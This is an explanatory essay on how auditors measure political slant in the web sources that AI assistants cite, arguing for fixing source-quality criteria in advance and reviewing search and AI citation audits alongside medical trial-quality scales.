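# Fixing Source Quality Criteria Before an Audit of the Sources AI Assistants Cite

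## What is the dispute over source quality and slant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can search the web before answering a question, and they link to some of the pages they find. On a disputed question, these citations sometimes come mostly from one side. An auditor, such as an academic, journalist, regulator or member of the developer's staff, can test for this imbalance by comparing the cited pages with the results of an independent search. If the assistant cites one side more than the search does, the developer can reply that the omitted pages were of poor quality.

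That answer may be correct, but it may also rest on a standard of quality that somebody picked after seeing which side it helped. One proposed remedy is for the parties to write down what counts as a good source, and date the document, before anyone sees how the sources divide.

The dispute predates AI assistants. In 2018 Donald Trump accused Google of suppressing conservative voices. According to The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics*, Google says that the 10,000 people who rate sources for its search engine judge expertise and trustworthiness but not ideology. AI citations are open to the same dispute, since critics will point to the share that goes to right-leaning outlets and developers to the share that goes to reliable ones. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, found that right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2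 per cent of the news citations from any of three providers' models, while outlets with high quality ratings received roughly nine in ten or more.

### How an assistant comes to cite a page

According to *Web search*, OpenAI's documentation for programmers, the model first decides whether to search, based on the content of the prompt. It then writes search queries, and reasoning models can also open a page and look for text inside it. Google's guidance for website owners describes a similar process for the AI features in its search engine. The model issues several related queries at once (Google calls this query fan-out), the ordinary ranking systems fetch pages from Google's index, and the answer links to pages that support it.

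A model consults many more pages than it cites. OpenAI lets programmers see the complete list of consulted pages alongside the shorter list of citations, and *Citations*, a documentation page from Grok's developer, xAI, separates the two lists in the same way. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, measured this gap by sending 651 questions about home internet service to a small ChatGPT model. For each question, the model wrote about four search queries, consulted 26 pages on average and cited 3. It cited only pages that its own searches had returned, including 44 per cent of the pages at the top of its results and under 4 per cent of those at ranks 11 to 20.

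Even among pages at the same rank, those from websites that the model recommends without searching had 1.6 times the odds of being cited, and Reddit threads had 0.3 times the odds. Both patterns could be seen as good judgement or as a preference for the familiar. The questions were commercial, so the exact figures may not apply to policy disputes, but the sequence of steps should.

Different models get very different results from these steps, including on political questions. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November 2026 election. Most pairs of models, given the same question on the same day, had less than a tenth of their sources in common. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, which Claude almost never cited. At least some of these models must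 therefore fall far from any single standard an auditor might apply.

### What a departure from the baseline can mean

The auditor compares the assistant's citations with a retrieval baseline, which is a set of sources on the same question found through a search independent of the assistant. Comparing the citations with the assistant's own list of consulted pages would test only how it chose which of those pages to cite, and would miss any slant in the wording of the queries or the ranking of the results.

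The steps before a model chooses its citations can matter more than that choice. Chen and Koudas searched Google's results for the pages ChatGPT had retrieved for the same queries, and 97 per cent of them were missing from the top 50. Most of the difference from an ordinary search had therefore arisen before the model chose what to cite. This complicates the developer's reply, because a model cannot have rejected a document as weak if it never retrieved it. The developer can still say that the ranking system filtered out weak documents, and Google does describe its AI features as relying on its core ranking and quality systems. If so, the quality standard is part of a ranking whose signals outsiders cannot fully observe.

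AI search tools also normally depart from ordinary search results on questions where nobody alleges bias. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found that on average 53 per cent of the domains behind Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, were absent from the top ten ordinary results, and 27 per cent from the top hundred. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that on debate questions, an average of 24 per cent of the sources that appeared in either the AI Overviews or the first page of ordinary results appeared in both. The overlap between Gemini and the ordinary results was 11 per cent.

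An ordinary search engine is not a neutral baseline either. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on 100 queries and found an overlap of 0.14, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top ranks. Google's overlap with each of its own AI systems was higher. An auditor who builds the baseline from Bing may therefore get a different balance of sides from one who uses Google. Some auditors do not use a search as the baseline. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) compares the audiences of the outlets that an Icelandic system cited with the political orientation of the population, and reports a lean to the right.

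So a departure needs an explanation, and there are more possibilities than the two the parties usually offer. The assistant may have selected well, passing over thin or unreliable pages that happened to come more from one side. It may be biased, passing over one side's pages whatever their merit. Or it may lack access to some pages. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, Nature and the New York Times, that Google's ordinary search and its AI Overviews both used repeatedly but Gemini never cited. All 21 use a crawler setting to refuse Gemini the use of their pages.

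Licensing deals and blocked access can have a similar effect. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), a press release from a British think tank, criticises AI tools for paying for some outlets and excluding others that block access. Adnkronos' *I chatbot di AI citano solo i media che tendono a sinistra?* (2026), an Italian news report on the same research, reports that the Guardian has a licensing deal and the Daily Mail restricts automated copying. Citations in Britain can therefore look tilted to the left without anybody having made an ideological choice. In such a case, a developer would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to quality, as would a critic who blamed only politics.

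### One hundred documents

To illustrate the dispute, suppose an auditor gathers a retrieval baseline of 100 documents on whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. Each document has a stance, the side it takes on the question. Stance belongs to the document, not its publisher, since a left-leaning newspaper can print an article against the restriction. The stance distribution is the share of documents on each side, which here is even, with 50 on side A and 50 on side B.

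The assistant cites 20 documents, 15 from side A and 5 from side B. Raw slant is one side's share among the cited sources minus its share in the baseline:

75 per cent − 50 per cent = 25 points towards A.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the assistant drew 20 documents at random from the 100, it would end up with 15 or more from side A about 1 time in 90, and with 15 or more from either side about 1 time in 44. (A real audit would want repeated runs and many questions, because the citations change from run to run. Chen and Koudas found that two ChatGPT runs on the same question and the same day shared only 15 per cent of their cited pages.)

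The developer replies that side B's documents are weaker. Testing that reply requires a quality criterion, a stated rule for deciding whether, or to what degree, a source is good enough to cite. Such a rule might require peer review, first-hand data, or a minimum score from an organisation that rates news outlets. Programmers already write such rules into software. OpenAI's documentation illustrates its domain filter with a question about semaglutide, a diabetes drug. The sample code restricts the search to five medical and official sites, including PubMed and the World Health Organization, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

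With a criterion in hand, the auditor can calculate the adjusted slant, which is the slant that remains when cited sources are compared only with baseline sources of the same rated quality. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Rate all the documents, cited and uncited, and sort them into quality bands.
2. In each band, subtract side A's share of the baseline documents from side A's share of the cited ones.
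3. Average these differences, giving each band a weight equal to the number of citations that fall in it.

If the result is near zero, the assistant treated documents of equal rated quality alike, and quality accounts for the gap. If it stays near 25, quality accounts for almost none of the gap. The reply explains all 25 points only if side A outnumbers side B three to one among baseline documents as good as those the assistant cited. One quality criterion might produce that ratio, while another might pass equal numbers from each side and leave all 25 points unexplained.

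The developer's short reply thus makes two claims. The first is the factual claim that side B's documents score lower on some criterion, which anyone with the documents and the criterion can check. The second is that this criterion is the right one to apply, which counting documents cannot settle. This second claim is open to abuse because a party can report the scores accurately and still have picked the criterion to get the result it wanted.

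### The argument for fixing the criterion first

The argument for pre-specification, which means fixing the criteria and analysis before seeing the data, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Quality is a legitimate reason to omit a source.
2. For most disputed questions, several quality criteria are defensible.
3. Defensible criteria can favour different sides of the same question.
4. Whoever sees the stance distribution before choosing a criterion can choose the one that gives the preferred result.
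5. Therefore a criterion that somebody chose afterwards is weak evidence for the result it gives.

Without the premise about legitimacy, raw slant would be the whole measure, and an assistant would have to cite junk in proportion to its supply. The claim that defensible criteria favour different sides is empirical and will not hold everywhere. On some questions, every reasonable standard will reject the same documents, so it makes no difference who chose the standard or when. The premise about opportunity does not require dishonesty. A developer who has noticed that side A has most of the peer-reviewed papers can sincerely come to think peer review is the obvious test.

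The conclusion is about the weight of the evidence and doesn't settle what is true. A post hoc criterion, one chosen or changed after its effect on the result was visible, may still be the best available, but it can no longer persuade someone who already doubted the developer.

A simple example shows how much of that power can be lost. Suppose there are five defensible criteria, and each independently clears a fair assistant with probability 0.8 and a slanted one with probability 0.2. If a developer commits to one criterion, a fair assistant is four times as likely to pass as a slanted one. If the developer instead tries all five and reports the best result, the assistant needs to pass only one. A fair assistant will do so more than 99.9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2⁵) and a slanted one about 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so the ratio drops from 4 to about 1.5. These probabilities are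 made up, and real criteria overlap, which would make the drop smaller. If they overlapped perfectly, there would be no drop.

The same argument applies to an auditor who sets out to find bias and sees the same 15 and 5. Requiring peer review might eliminate the slant, so the auditor chooses a looser but also defensible rule, perhaps accepting any signed article from an identifiable organisation. Under that rule, side B's documents look as good as side A's and the slant remains. On the same invented numbers, a slanted assistant fails any one criterion with probability 0.8 and a fair assistant fails it with probability 0.2. An auditor who needs only one failure in five therefore gets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, whereas committing to one criterion in advance would have given a ratio of 4. A reader who discounts the developer's choice of standard has to discount the auditor's for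 the same reason.

Privately deciding on a quality criterion in advance would not help either party much, because the other side could not tell whether the choice was made later. Preregistration addresses this by recording the choice in a dated document that others can check. In the hundred-document example, the auditor or the developer would file the quality criterion and the method of comparison before anyone counted the stances. A developer with written quality rules might already have such a record, provided it can show that the rules predate the dispute and that the assistant applied them.

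The proposal has met three main objections. The first is that the criteria are already public, because rating organisations publish their scores and search companies publish guidance on quality, so nobody can invent a standard after the fact. The second is that fixed rules are rigid and will misjudge sources that their drafters did not foresee. The third is that an auditor could do as well by reporting the result under every defensible criterion, a practice known as multiverse analysis, without committing to one.

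## How have audits of search engines and AI assistants handled source quality?

In 2019 The Economist tested Google's claim that it rewards quality. It estimated how many links each news outlet would get if only audience and accuracy counted. Using a browser with no search history in a politically centrist part of Kansas, it searched Google's news tab for 31 terms for each day of 2018, which produced about 175,000 links. It then built a statistical model to predict each outlet's share of the links for each term. The model's measures of reach were the outlet's popularity on social media and how often it covered the topic. Its measures of quality were ratings from fact-checking websites, tallies of Pulitzer prizes, and a YouGov poll on Americans' trust in 37 news sources.

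If Google favoured the left, left-wing outlets would get more links than the model predicted and right-wing outlets would get fewer. According to Fox News's report on the study, the model predicted 9.2 per cent of the links for the New York Times and 2.6 per cent for Fox News, and they got 7.7 and 3.2 per cent. The model had predicted 3.5 times as many links for the Times as for Fox, but the Times got only 2.4 times as many, so any favouritism between the two slightly helped Fox. The raw count alone could suggest the opposite. Most far-right outlets got few links, as did Daily Kos, a far-left site. The Economist attributed the far-right outlets' low numbers to their poor trust scores.

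Individual search terms gave different results. The New York Times got more links than predicted for "Trump", and Fox News got far more than predicted for "crime". The Economist inferred that Google boosts viral articles, reasoning that left-wing outlets publish the most incendiary stories about Trump and right-wing outlets publish more gory crime coverage. That is plausible, but The Economist proposed this explanation after seeing which way the results for each term leaned, and reports no separate test of it.

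The study partly responded to PJ Media, a conservative blog, which claimed that liberal sites got 96 per cent of the results for "Trump" on Google's news page. As The Economist reports it, that figure is a raw share for a single search term, with no adjustment for quality and no baseline for the share liberal sites would get from an even-handed search. The Economist also found the Times over-represented in results for "Trump", so it disagrees with PJ Media less about that term than about whether the term is typical.

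The Economist acknowledges that its model will be partisan if fact-checkers and Pulitzer voters are. The article also doesn't separate quality from reach, so readers can't tell how much of the Times's 9.2 per cent came from its reputation and how much from its size. Nor does it explain how the newspaper weighted the model's inputs. If it estimated the weights from Google's own results, as is common with predictive models, the model could have reproduced some of the slant it was meant to detect. For example, if Google favoured left-wing outlets and those outlets won more Pulitzers, the model would predict more links for outlets with Pulitzers, and therefore a large share for the left.

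The Economist took the premise that results should reflect accuracy and audience size from Google's public claims, which limited the newspaper's freedom to pick a standard. But the article does not say that the newspaper fixed its measures or weights before collecting the links, and it mentions no preregistration.

### Baselines without a quality measure

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, used actual articles as their baseline instead of a prediction. In November 2017 they tracked 188 search terms about trending hard news in the United States and recorded the three articles in Google's Top Stories box every minute for 24 hours. For the baseline, they collected articles on 178 of those terms from GDELT, a global news database. They took each outlet's political leaning from a dataset of the news that liberal and conservative Facebook users share.

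Google's box had 3.2 articles from left-leaning outlets for every one from a right-leaning outlet, and GDELT had 2.2. Among articles with a known leaning, left-leaning outlets supplied 76 per cent of those in the box and 69 per cent of those in GDELT, a raw difference of 7 points. Most of the lean was therefore already in the supply of news. The 7 points are uncertain, because the Facebook dataset had no rating for the outlets behind 84 per cent of the GDELT articles, compared with 32 per cent of Google's. The comparison also did not measure quality, so it cannot show whether the 7 points reflect better journalism or bias.

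Quality may play a part. For *Google News serves conservatives and liberals similar results, but favors mainstream media*, Lewis and Nechushtai (2018) asked 168 people in six US states to search Google News for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump before the 2016 election. Liberals and conservatives got almost identical sources, and 49 per cent of the recommendations went to five national organisations that people tend to see as centre-left. They say Google News favours outlets that do original reporting, publish a lot, respond quickly to events and employ many people. None of these criteria is political, but they disadvantage right-wing commentary sites, which tend to be small and do little reporting of their own. A critic might accept original reporting as a mark of quality but object that a large staff shows only size.

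*Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), which covered Brazil, Britain and the United States, scored outlets for quality and reported an apparently systematic lean to the left. But an outlet's prominence did not closely follow its quality score. In Britain, the outlet with the second most results had a lower score than the Guardian, the Independent, the Telegraph and Sky News. The paper suggests that if traditional media lean left, Google will reproduce that lean, which fits what Trielli and Diakopoulos found in GDELT.

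Other auditors use the public as a benchmark. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) uses polls and election results, as well as news coverage. In the Icelandic audit, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, the researchers could match 153 references to a surveyed outlet, and 57 per cent of these were to outlets with right-leaning audiences. An auditor who compares citations with voters cannot adjust for source quality, because a population contains no uncited documents to rate.

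### Leaning and quality as separate results

Most of the recent audits measure both the leaning and the quality of sources but analyse them separately. A variation on the hundred-document example shows why this can't settle the dispute. Suppose the baseline again has 50 documents on each side, and 50 of the 100 are of high quality. The assistant cites 20 documents, all of high quality, and 16 of them are from side A. An audit would report that the assistant leans 30 points towards A and cites documents that are better on average than those in the baseline. If 40 of the 50 high-quality documents are on side A, quality explains the whole gap, since a fair draw from them would also be 80 per cent A. If only 25 of them are on side A, quality explains none of the gap, but the audit would report the same averages.

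Yang's study of AI search covers about 366,000 citations that 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave to real users between March and May 2025. About 33,000 of these went to news outlets. Yang measured each outlet's political leaning by the party registration of the Twitter users who share it, and took quality scores from other researchers, who had combined several existing sets of ratings in 2023. Left-leaning outlets received 26.3 per cent of the news citations from Google's models, 23.6 per cent from Perplexity's and 14.5 per cent from OpenAI's. Most of the rest went to outlets that Yang classed as centrist.

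Yang's regressions adjust for the topic and purpose of the question, the user's country and other factors, but they treat the share of left-leaning citations and the share of high-quality citations as separate outcomes. They therefore do not compare left- and right-leaning outlets of equal quality. The study also has no retrieval baseline.

After these adjustments, OpenAI's models cited more high-quality outlets and fewer left-leaning ones than Perplexity's, while Google's models did the reverse. This bears on the quality defence because, if citing better outlets meant citing more left-leaning ones, the two shares should have risen together. But three providers are a small sample, and two centrist news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press, account for 35 per cent of OpenAI's news citations. The pattern also doesn't show whether quality explains the near absence of right-leaning outlets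 that conservative critics complain about.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares AI search engines with ordinary ones, which Yang's study does not do. The researchers ran 55,936 queries on six AI search engines and on Google and Bing. Most of the queries came from topics trending in the United States, and 2,281 were controversial questions from an existing dataset. The researchers took their ratings of political leaning and credibility from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news outlets. All eight engines leaned left on average, so a leftward lean does not by itself distinguish an AI assistant from an ordinary search engine. On credibility, four of the six AI engines fell between Google and Bing.

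A few websites largely determined the credibility results. Wikipedia accounted for 32 per cent of all appearances by rated websites, and its score was −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10. Gemini, which gave Wikipedia 41 per cent of its citations, had the lowest credibility of any engine. Bing had the highest, mainly because 28 per cent of its rated results were from bing.com and 9 per cent from cambridge.org. An engine could thus raise its score by linking to its own pages, which has little to do with choosing good sources on a disputed question.

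Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish websites that only the AI engines returned from websites that only Google or Bing returned. A website's popularity and its number of outgoing links influenced the classifier most. The inputs also included MBFC's ratings for bias and factual reporting, but neither was among the six most influential. This is only weak evidence that neither politics nor quality drives the difference, since MBFC covers only news websites and the researchers filled in missing ratings with averages.

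*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared the websites in Google's AI Overviews with those in its ordinary results for the same queries, using about 11,400 real search queries and 243 countries. It also relied on MBFC. The AI Overviews linked to significantly fewer left-leaning sources, more centrist and right-leaning ones, and more low-credibility ones. The political difference was the opposite of the one conservatives allege. Yang's review of earlier work describes a similar pattern in an audit by Jaidka and Furniturewala, who sent more than 80,000 queries to a GPT-4o search tool and to Google News. The AI tool returned more low-quality content and leaned slightly less to the left.

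Google's AI Overviews choose worse sources on average by MBFC's ratings, so better source quality cannot explain the gap that Aral and colleagues found. Lower quality might explain it. If MBFC tends to rate right-leaning outlets lower, a system that gives little weight to credibility will cite more of them even without a preference for the right. Aral and colleagues report the two differences separately, which leaves no way to check this. MBFC's ratings covered only about a fifth of the websites, and none of the study's seven topic categories was politics, so the result may not hold for policy disputes.

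The same problem arises with ordinary news search. In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, Poudel and Weninger (2025) searched the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 57 debate topics in September 2024, first in neutral form and then with "Biden" or "Trump" added. According to MBFC's ratings, Google's sources leaned less to the right than those of the other two engines and scored higher for factual reporting. Google may show fewer right-leaning outlets because it favors factual sources, or MBFC may mark right-leaning outlets down unfairly. The paper's statistical model of leaning omits factual reporting, so it can't show how far one result accounts for the other. The paper is also inconsistent about which engine's sources are the most factual. Its results put Google first, but its discussion describes DuckDuckGo's scores as consistently high and Google's as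 more variable.

Auditors also measured partisanship and reliability separately before AI search. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) found that strong Democrats and strong Republicans saw similar amounts of both partisan and unreliable news in their results. It attributed the larger differences between the groups to what they chose to read.

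### Leaning and reliability together

A few studies look at political leaning and reliability together. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) plots both ratings for the sources that GPT models with web search cited when checking political claims. The reliability scores came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and the leaning scores came from the Twitter-based dataset that Yang also used. The models tended to cite left-leaning sources with high reliability ratings. The most common combination was a perfect NewsGuard score and a leaning of −0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, which are the ratings of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A developer would hope to see this pattern, but the plot covers only cited sources, so it cannot show whether the models left out right-leaning sources that were just as reliable.

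*The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025), an audit of search results on LGBTIQ+ issues, comes closer to providing the data an adjustment needs. It counts the results of each political orientation within each range of NewsGuard scores for Google, Bing, Mojeek and Yandex. A reader could use such counts to calculate one engine's adjusted slant, with another engine as the baseline. Its authors also note that right-leaning content tends to have lower NewsGuard scores, but they are reluctant to dismiss this as biased labelling.

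Wikipedia's editors could answer a charge of slant just as an AI developer would, by saying that they are supposed to cite reliable sources. Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, tested that answer more explicitly, using English Wikipedia's citations as of May 2020. (This Yang is not the author of the AI search study.) They scored each outlet by the politics of its Facebook followers, from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative, and the average citation scored −0.51. They then regressed political leaning on MBFC's reliability classes and the topics of the Wikipedia articles.

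If editors ended up on the left because they chose reliable outlets, the citations should become more liberal as reliability rises. With the topic variables set to zero, the regression gives these scores:

| MBFC reliability class | Predicted leaning |
|---|---|
| Very high | −0.40 |
| High | −0.65 |
| Mostly factual | −0.56 |
| Mixed | −0.76 |
| Low | −0.47 |
| Very low | −0.49 |

Every reliability class leans liberal, but the lean does not rise or fall steadily with reliability, and the most liberal class has only mixed reliability. The whole regression accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in leaning, so reliability, at least as MBFC measures it, does not explain the lean.

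The details depend on how MBFC rates a few large sites. It rates the Guardian mixed, and the Guardian accounts for more than half of the citations to very liberal outlets. It rates YouTube low, even though YouTube hosts videos of every kind and has no editorial policy. When Yang and Colavizza removed YouTube, the association between low reliability and a more conservative leaning disappeared.

The study also doesn't compare the sources editors cited with the coverage available to them. If the available coverage leaned left at every level of reliability, editors who drew from it evenly would produce the same table. The result counts against the claim that editors lean left because they prefer reliable outlets, but it doesn't show that they favour liberal outlets over equally reliable conservative ones.

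### What the auditors fixed beforehand

Neither Yang and Colavizza nor Aral and colleagues report any preregistration, although Aral and colleagues recommend it to other scientists who study AI search. Yang, Zhang and colleagues and Poudel and Weninger also don't mention it in their main texts, and Trielli and Diakopoulos don't mention it in their methods section.

The auditors who measured quality mostly used other people's ratings. This is a partial safeguard, because an auditor who borrows a rating can't lower an outlet's score after seeing which way the outlet leans. It also partly supports the objection that public ratings already fix the criteria. But the auditors still had to choose a rating and decide how to use it, and they left no dated record of those decisions. Yang counted an outlet as high-quality if it scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Aral and colleagues merged MBFC's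 medium and low credibility tiers. Zhang and colleagues had a category but no score for 51 per cent of the ratings, so they used the category's average.

How an audit treats the worst sources matters most for the quality defence. Poudel and Weninger excluded sources that MBFC labels as conspiracy or satire. Aral and colleagues dropped a similar group from their comparison of political leaning, partly because MBFC does not sort it into left and right. These decisions are reasonable, and the group made up less than half a per cent of Aral and colleagues' data. But on a topic that attracts many conspiracy sites, the same rule would remove the pages that a developer has the best reason to omit. Nothing suggests that any of these researchers chose a rule for its effect on the result, but readers cannot confirm that they didn't.

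These audits also rate whole outlets, often by their audiences' politics, rather than individual documents. So none of them measures a document's stance on a particular question, which the hundred-document comparison requires.

| Audit | Comparison set | Quality measure | Slant after adjusting for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | Predicted share of links | Fact-checkers' ratings, Pulitzer prizes, trust poll | None overall; left on "Trump", right on "crime" |
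| PJ Media's count | None | None | No adjustment |
| Trielli and Diakopoulos | News articles in GDELT | None | No adjustment |
| Yang and Colavizza | None | MBFC | Liberal lean remained |
| Yang | None | Combined ratings from several organisations | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Google and Bing | MBFC | Not tested |
| Poudel and Weninger | Three news search engines, compared with one another | MBFC | Not tested |
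| Aral and colleagues | Google's ordinary results | MBFC | Not tested |

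## How far can the choice of quality criterion move the measured slant?

Most of the audits that measured quality left it out of their calculation of slant, so their results do not show how much a different quality standard would have changed the slant they measured. A worked example can show how large the effect could be. The best evidence on how much real standards disagree comes from medicine, where reviewers have long graded clinical trials for quality, and from research on the organisations that rate news sites.

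The three steps for calculating adjusted slant fit into one formula:

adjusted slant = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × (cₖ − bₖ)

Here k is a quality band, such as "passes" or "fails", and Σ sums over all the bands. N is the number of documents the assistant cited, and nₖ is the number of those in band k. Side A's share of the cited documents in band k is cₖ, and its share of the baseline documents in band k is bₖ.

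Suppose 30 of side A's 50 baseline documents and 10 of side B's 50 pass a criterion. Of the assistant's 20 citations, 16 pass (12 from side A) and 4 fail (3 from side A). Among the documents that pass, side A has 75 per cent of the citations and 75 per cent of the baseline, a difference of zero. Among those that fail, it has 75 per cent of the citations and 33 per cent of the baseline, a difference of 42 points. Weighting each difference by its group's share of the citations gives an adjusted slant of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 42, or about 8 points.

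The measured slant also depends on how the auditor weights the quality bands. Weighting them by their share of the baseline gives the failing band 60 per cent of the weight, although the assistant took only four documents from it, and produces a slant of 25 points. Weighting by citations tests the developer's reply better, because it compares the assistant with an even-handed one that chose documents of the same quality. But an auditor who could switch between the two weightings after seeing both results would have another way to choose the answer.

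The formula can be simplified, because the average of cₖ across the bands, weighted by citations, is side A's share of all citations, which is 75 per cent under any criterion. The adjusted slant is therefore 75 per cent minus the share side A would be expected to get if the assistant kept the same mix of quality and chose evenly within each band, and only this expected share depends on the criterion.

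### Three criteria for the same 20 citations

For simplicity, suppose all 20 cited documents pass whichever criterion the auditor applies. Then only the passing band counts, so the expected share is side A's share of the baseline documents that pass. The table gives three invented criteria for documents about restricting meat consumption.

| Criterion | Side A documents that pass | Side B documents that pass | Side A's expected share | Adjusted slant |
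|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review or official statistics | 30 | 10 | 75% | 0 points |
| Named author who lists sources | 24 | 24 | 50% | 25 points |
| Publisher with a corrections policy | 30 | 45 | 40% | 35 points |

The assistant's citations are the same in every row. A developer who chose the first criterion could say that quality explains the whole gap. A critic who chose the third could say that the raw figure of 25 points understates the slant, because side B has more good documents than side A.

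How much a criterion changes the result depends on the ratio between the two sides' pass rates, which is three to one in the first row, one to one in the second and two to three in the third. A strict criterion therefore does not necessarily change the result more than a loose one. A rule that let through 15 documents from each side would give the same 25 points as one that let through all 100.

The possible results range more widely than those in the table. If all 20 cited documents must meet the criterion, it has to admit at least 15 documents from side A and 5 from side B. A criterion that admitted only those 15 from side A and all 50 from side B would give a slant of 52 points towards A. One that admitted all 50 from side A and only those 5 from side B would give 16 points towards B. Either criterion would be hard to defend. A subtler problem is a criterion that admits only the 20 documents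 the assistant cited, because the measured slant is then exactly zero. A developer could therefore always clear the assistant by describing its preferences in enough detail and calling the description a quality standard.

Sampling error is smaller than the range in the table. If an even-handed assistant drew 20 documents from a pool of 100 split equally between the two sides, side A's share of the citations would have a standard error of about 10 points. The gap between the first and third criteria is 35 points, and it isn't due to luck in the assistant's draw, because all three criteria are applied to the same draw.

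Repeating the exercise on 100 similar questions would reduce the standard error to about 1 point if the citations were independent. The gap between criteria would still be 35 points if the documents on the other questions divided in the same way. A large audit can therefore report a very precise figure whose size is mostly due to the choice of criterion.

### Picking from a longer list

Real criteria may disagree less than those three, but a developer or critic may also have more than three to choose from. A simple model shows how far picking a criterion can move the result. Suppose the true slant, as a perfect measure of quality would give it, is 10 points towards A. There are 20 defensible criteria, and each gives an estimate with a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 6 points, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between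 4 and 16.

Somebody who commits to one of these criteria in advance will report 10 points on average. A developer who tries all 20 can report the lowest result instead. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. Here that is 1.87 × 6, or about 11 points, so the developer will report about −1 on average, a very slight lean towards B. The chance of finding a result at zero or below rises from about 5 per cent with one criterion to about 62 per cent with 20. A critic who reports the highest result will get about 10 + 11, or 21 points, on average, roughly twice the true slant.

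The assumption of independence exaggerates the danger because criteria can overlap. Peer-reviewed papers, for example, nearly always have named authors and lists of sources. If the estimates from any two criteria have a correlation of 0.8, then 80 per cent of the variance comes from errors that all the criteria share. Those errors raise or lower every estimate together, so they don't affect how far the lowest estimate falls below the others. The other 20 per cent of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 6 × √0.2, or about 2.7 points. On average, the lowest of the 20 estimates is then about 1.87 × 2.7, or 5 points, below the truth, which puts it at 5, and the highest is at 15.

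| Criteria tried | Lowest and highest if independent | Lowest and highest if correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| 5 | 3 and 17 | 7 and 13 |
| 10 | 1 and 19 | 6 and 14 |
| 20 | −1 and 21 | 5 and 15 |

The first few criteria tried account for most of the movement in the measured slant. With five independent criteria, the lowest result already averages 3 points, so shifting the slant doesn't require a long or even a deliberate search. This doesn't show whether people do lean towards the convenient criterion, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

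The model's result depends on the spread and the correlation, both of which are assumed. The three criteria in the earlier table have a standard deviation of 18 points, three times the model's figure, but the table's figures are also invented.

### How much quality scales disagree in medicine

Medical researchers have faced a similar choice for decades. A systematic review combines the results of many trials of a treatment, and reviewers often check whether results differ between the better and worse trials. To do so, they need a scale for rating trial quality.

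Protogerou and Hagger (2019), in *A Case For a Study Quality Appraisal in Survey Studies in Psychology*, recount the best-known test of whether the choice of quality scale matters. Jüni and colleagues (1999) used each of 25 existing scales to sort the same 17 trials into high and low quality. The trials compared low-molecular-weight heparin, a newer form of a drug that prevents blood clots, with standard heparin in surgical patients. On six scales, the newer drug was significantly better only in the low-quality trials, on seven it was significantly better only in the high-quality trials, and on the remaining twelve the two groups of trials gave similar results.

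A reviewer who favoured the newer drug could thus have chosen from seven published scales on which the best trials supported it and the worst did not, while a sceptic could have chosen from six that supported the opposite conclusion. The newer drug's estimated reduction in clots in the high-quality trials ranged from 10 to 37 per cent, depending on the scale. The margins of error around those two figures overlap, and with so few trials some of the 25 scales would have given different results by chance, but a reviewer can pick a chance difference as easily as a real one.

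Assendelft, Koes and colleagues, whose scale was among the 25, objected in a letter, *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* (2000), that Jüni and colleagues had tested its 1991 version, which had since been changed. The comparison may therefore overstate how much the best scales of 1999 disagreed. But a reviewer looking for a convenient scale could still have cited an old one, because it was in print.

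Brouwers, Johnston and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews*, were more selective. They looked for scales with published evidence of validity and reliability, and applied four to the trials behind Canadian guidelines on cancer treatment. For a guideline on chemotherapy and radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, which drew on 20 comparisons from 18 trials, the four scales rated 2, 12, 14 and 14 comparisons as high quality. The two scales that each rated 14 as high quality agreed on only 11 of them. For a guideline on colon cancer with 11 comparisons, the counts were 0, 6, 8 and 9.

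The counts of 2 and 0 came from the shortest scale, which had three items on randomisation, blinding and dropouts. Cancer trials seldom use placebos, which makes blinding difficult, and their reports often give little detail about how patients were assigned to treatments, so most of them lost the same points. A source criterion can have the same flaw. Peer review is a demanding test for a scientific claim, but even careful work by people who argue from religious liberty or local experience would nearly always fail it.

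Yet the choice of scale made no difference to the medical conclusions. Across all 20 head and neck comparisons, adding chemotherapy reduced the odds of death by 38 per cent. Among the comparisons that each scale rated as high quality, the reduction ranged from 38 to 47 per cent, and all four results were statistically significant. The colon cancer results showed no significant benefit under any scale. Brouwers and colleagues concluded that grading the trials would almost certainly not have changed the guidelines, and decided not to use numerical scoring routinely.

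The reason is the same one that made strictness irrelevant in the hundred-document example. Changing the scale replaced many of the trials, but the trials it added had results similar to those it removed. The same would happen in an audit of citations if several criteria passed very different documents but the same proportion from each side. An auditor cannot assume this, but can check it by counting.

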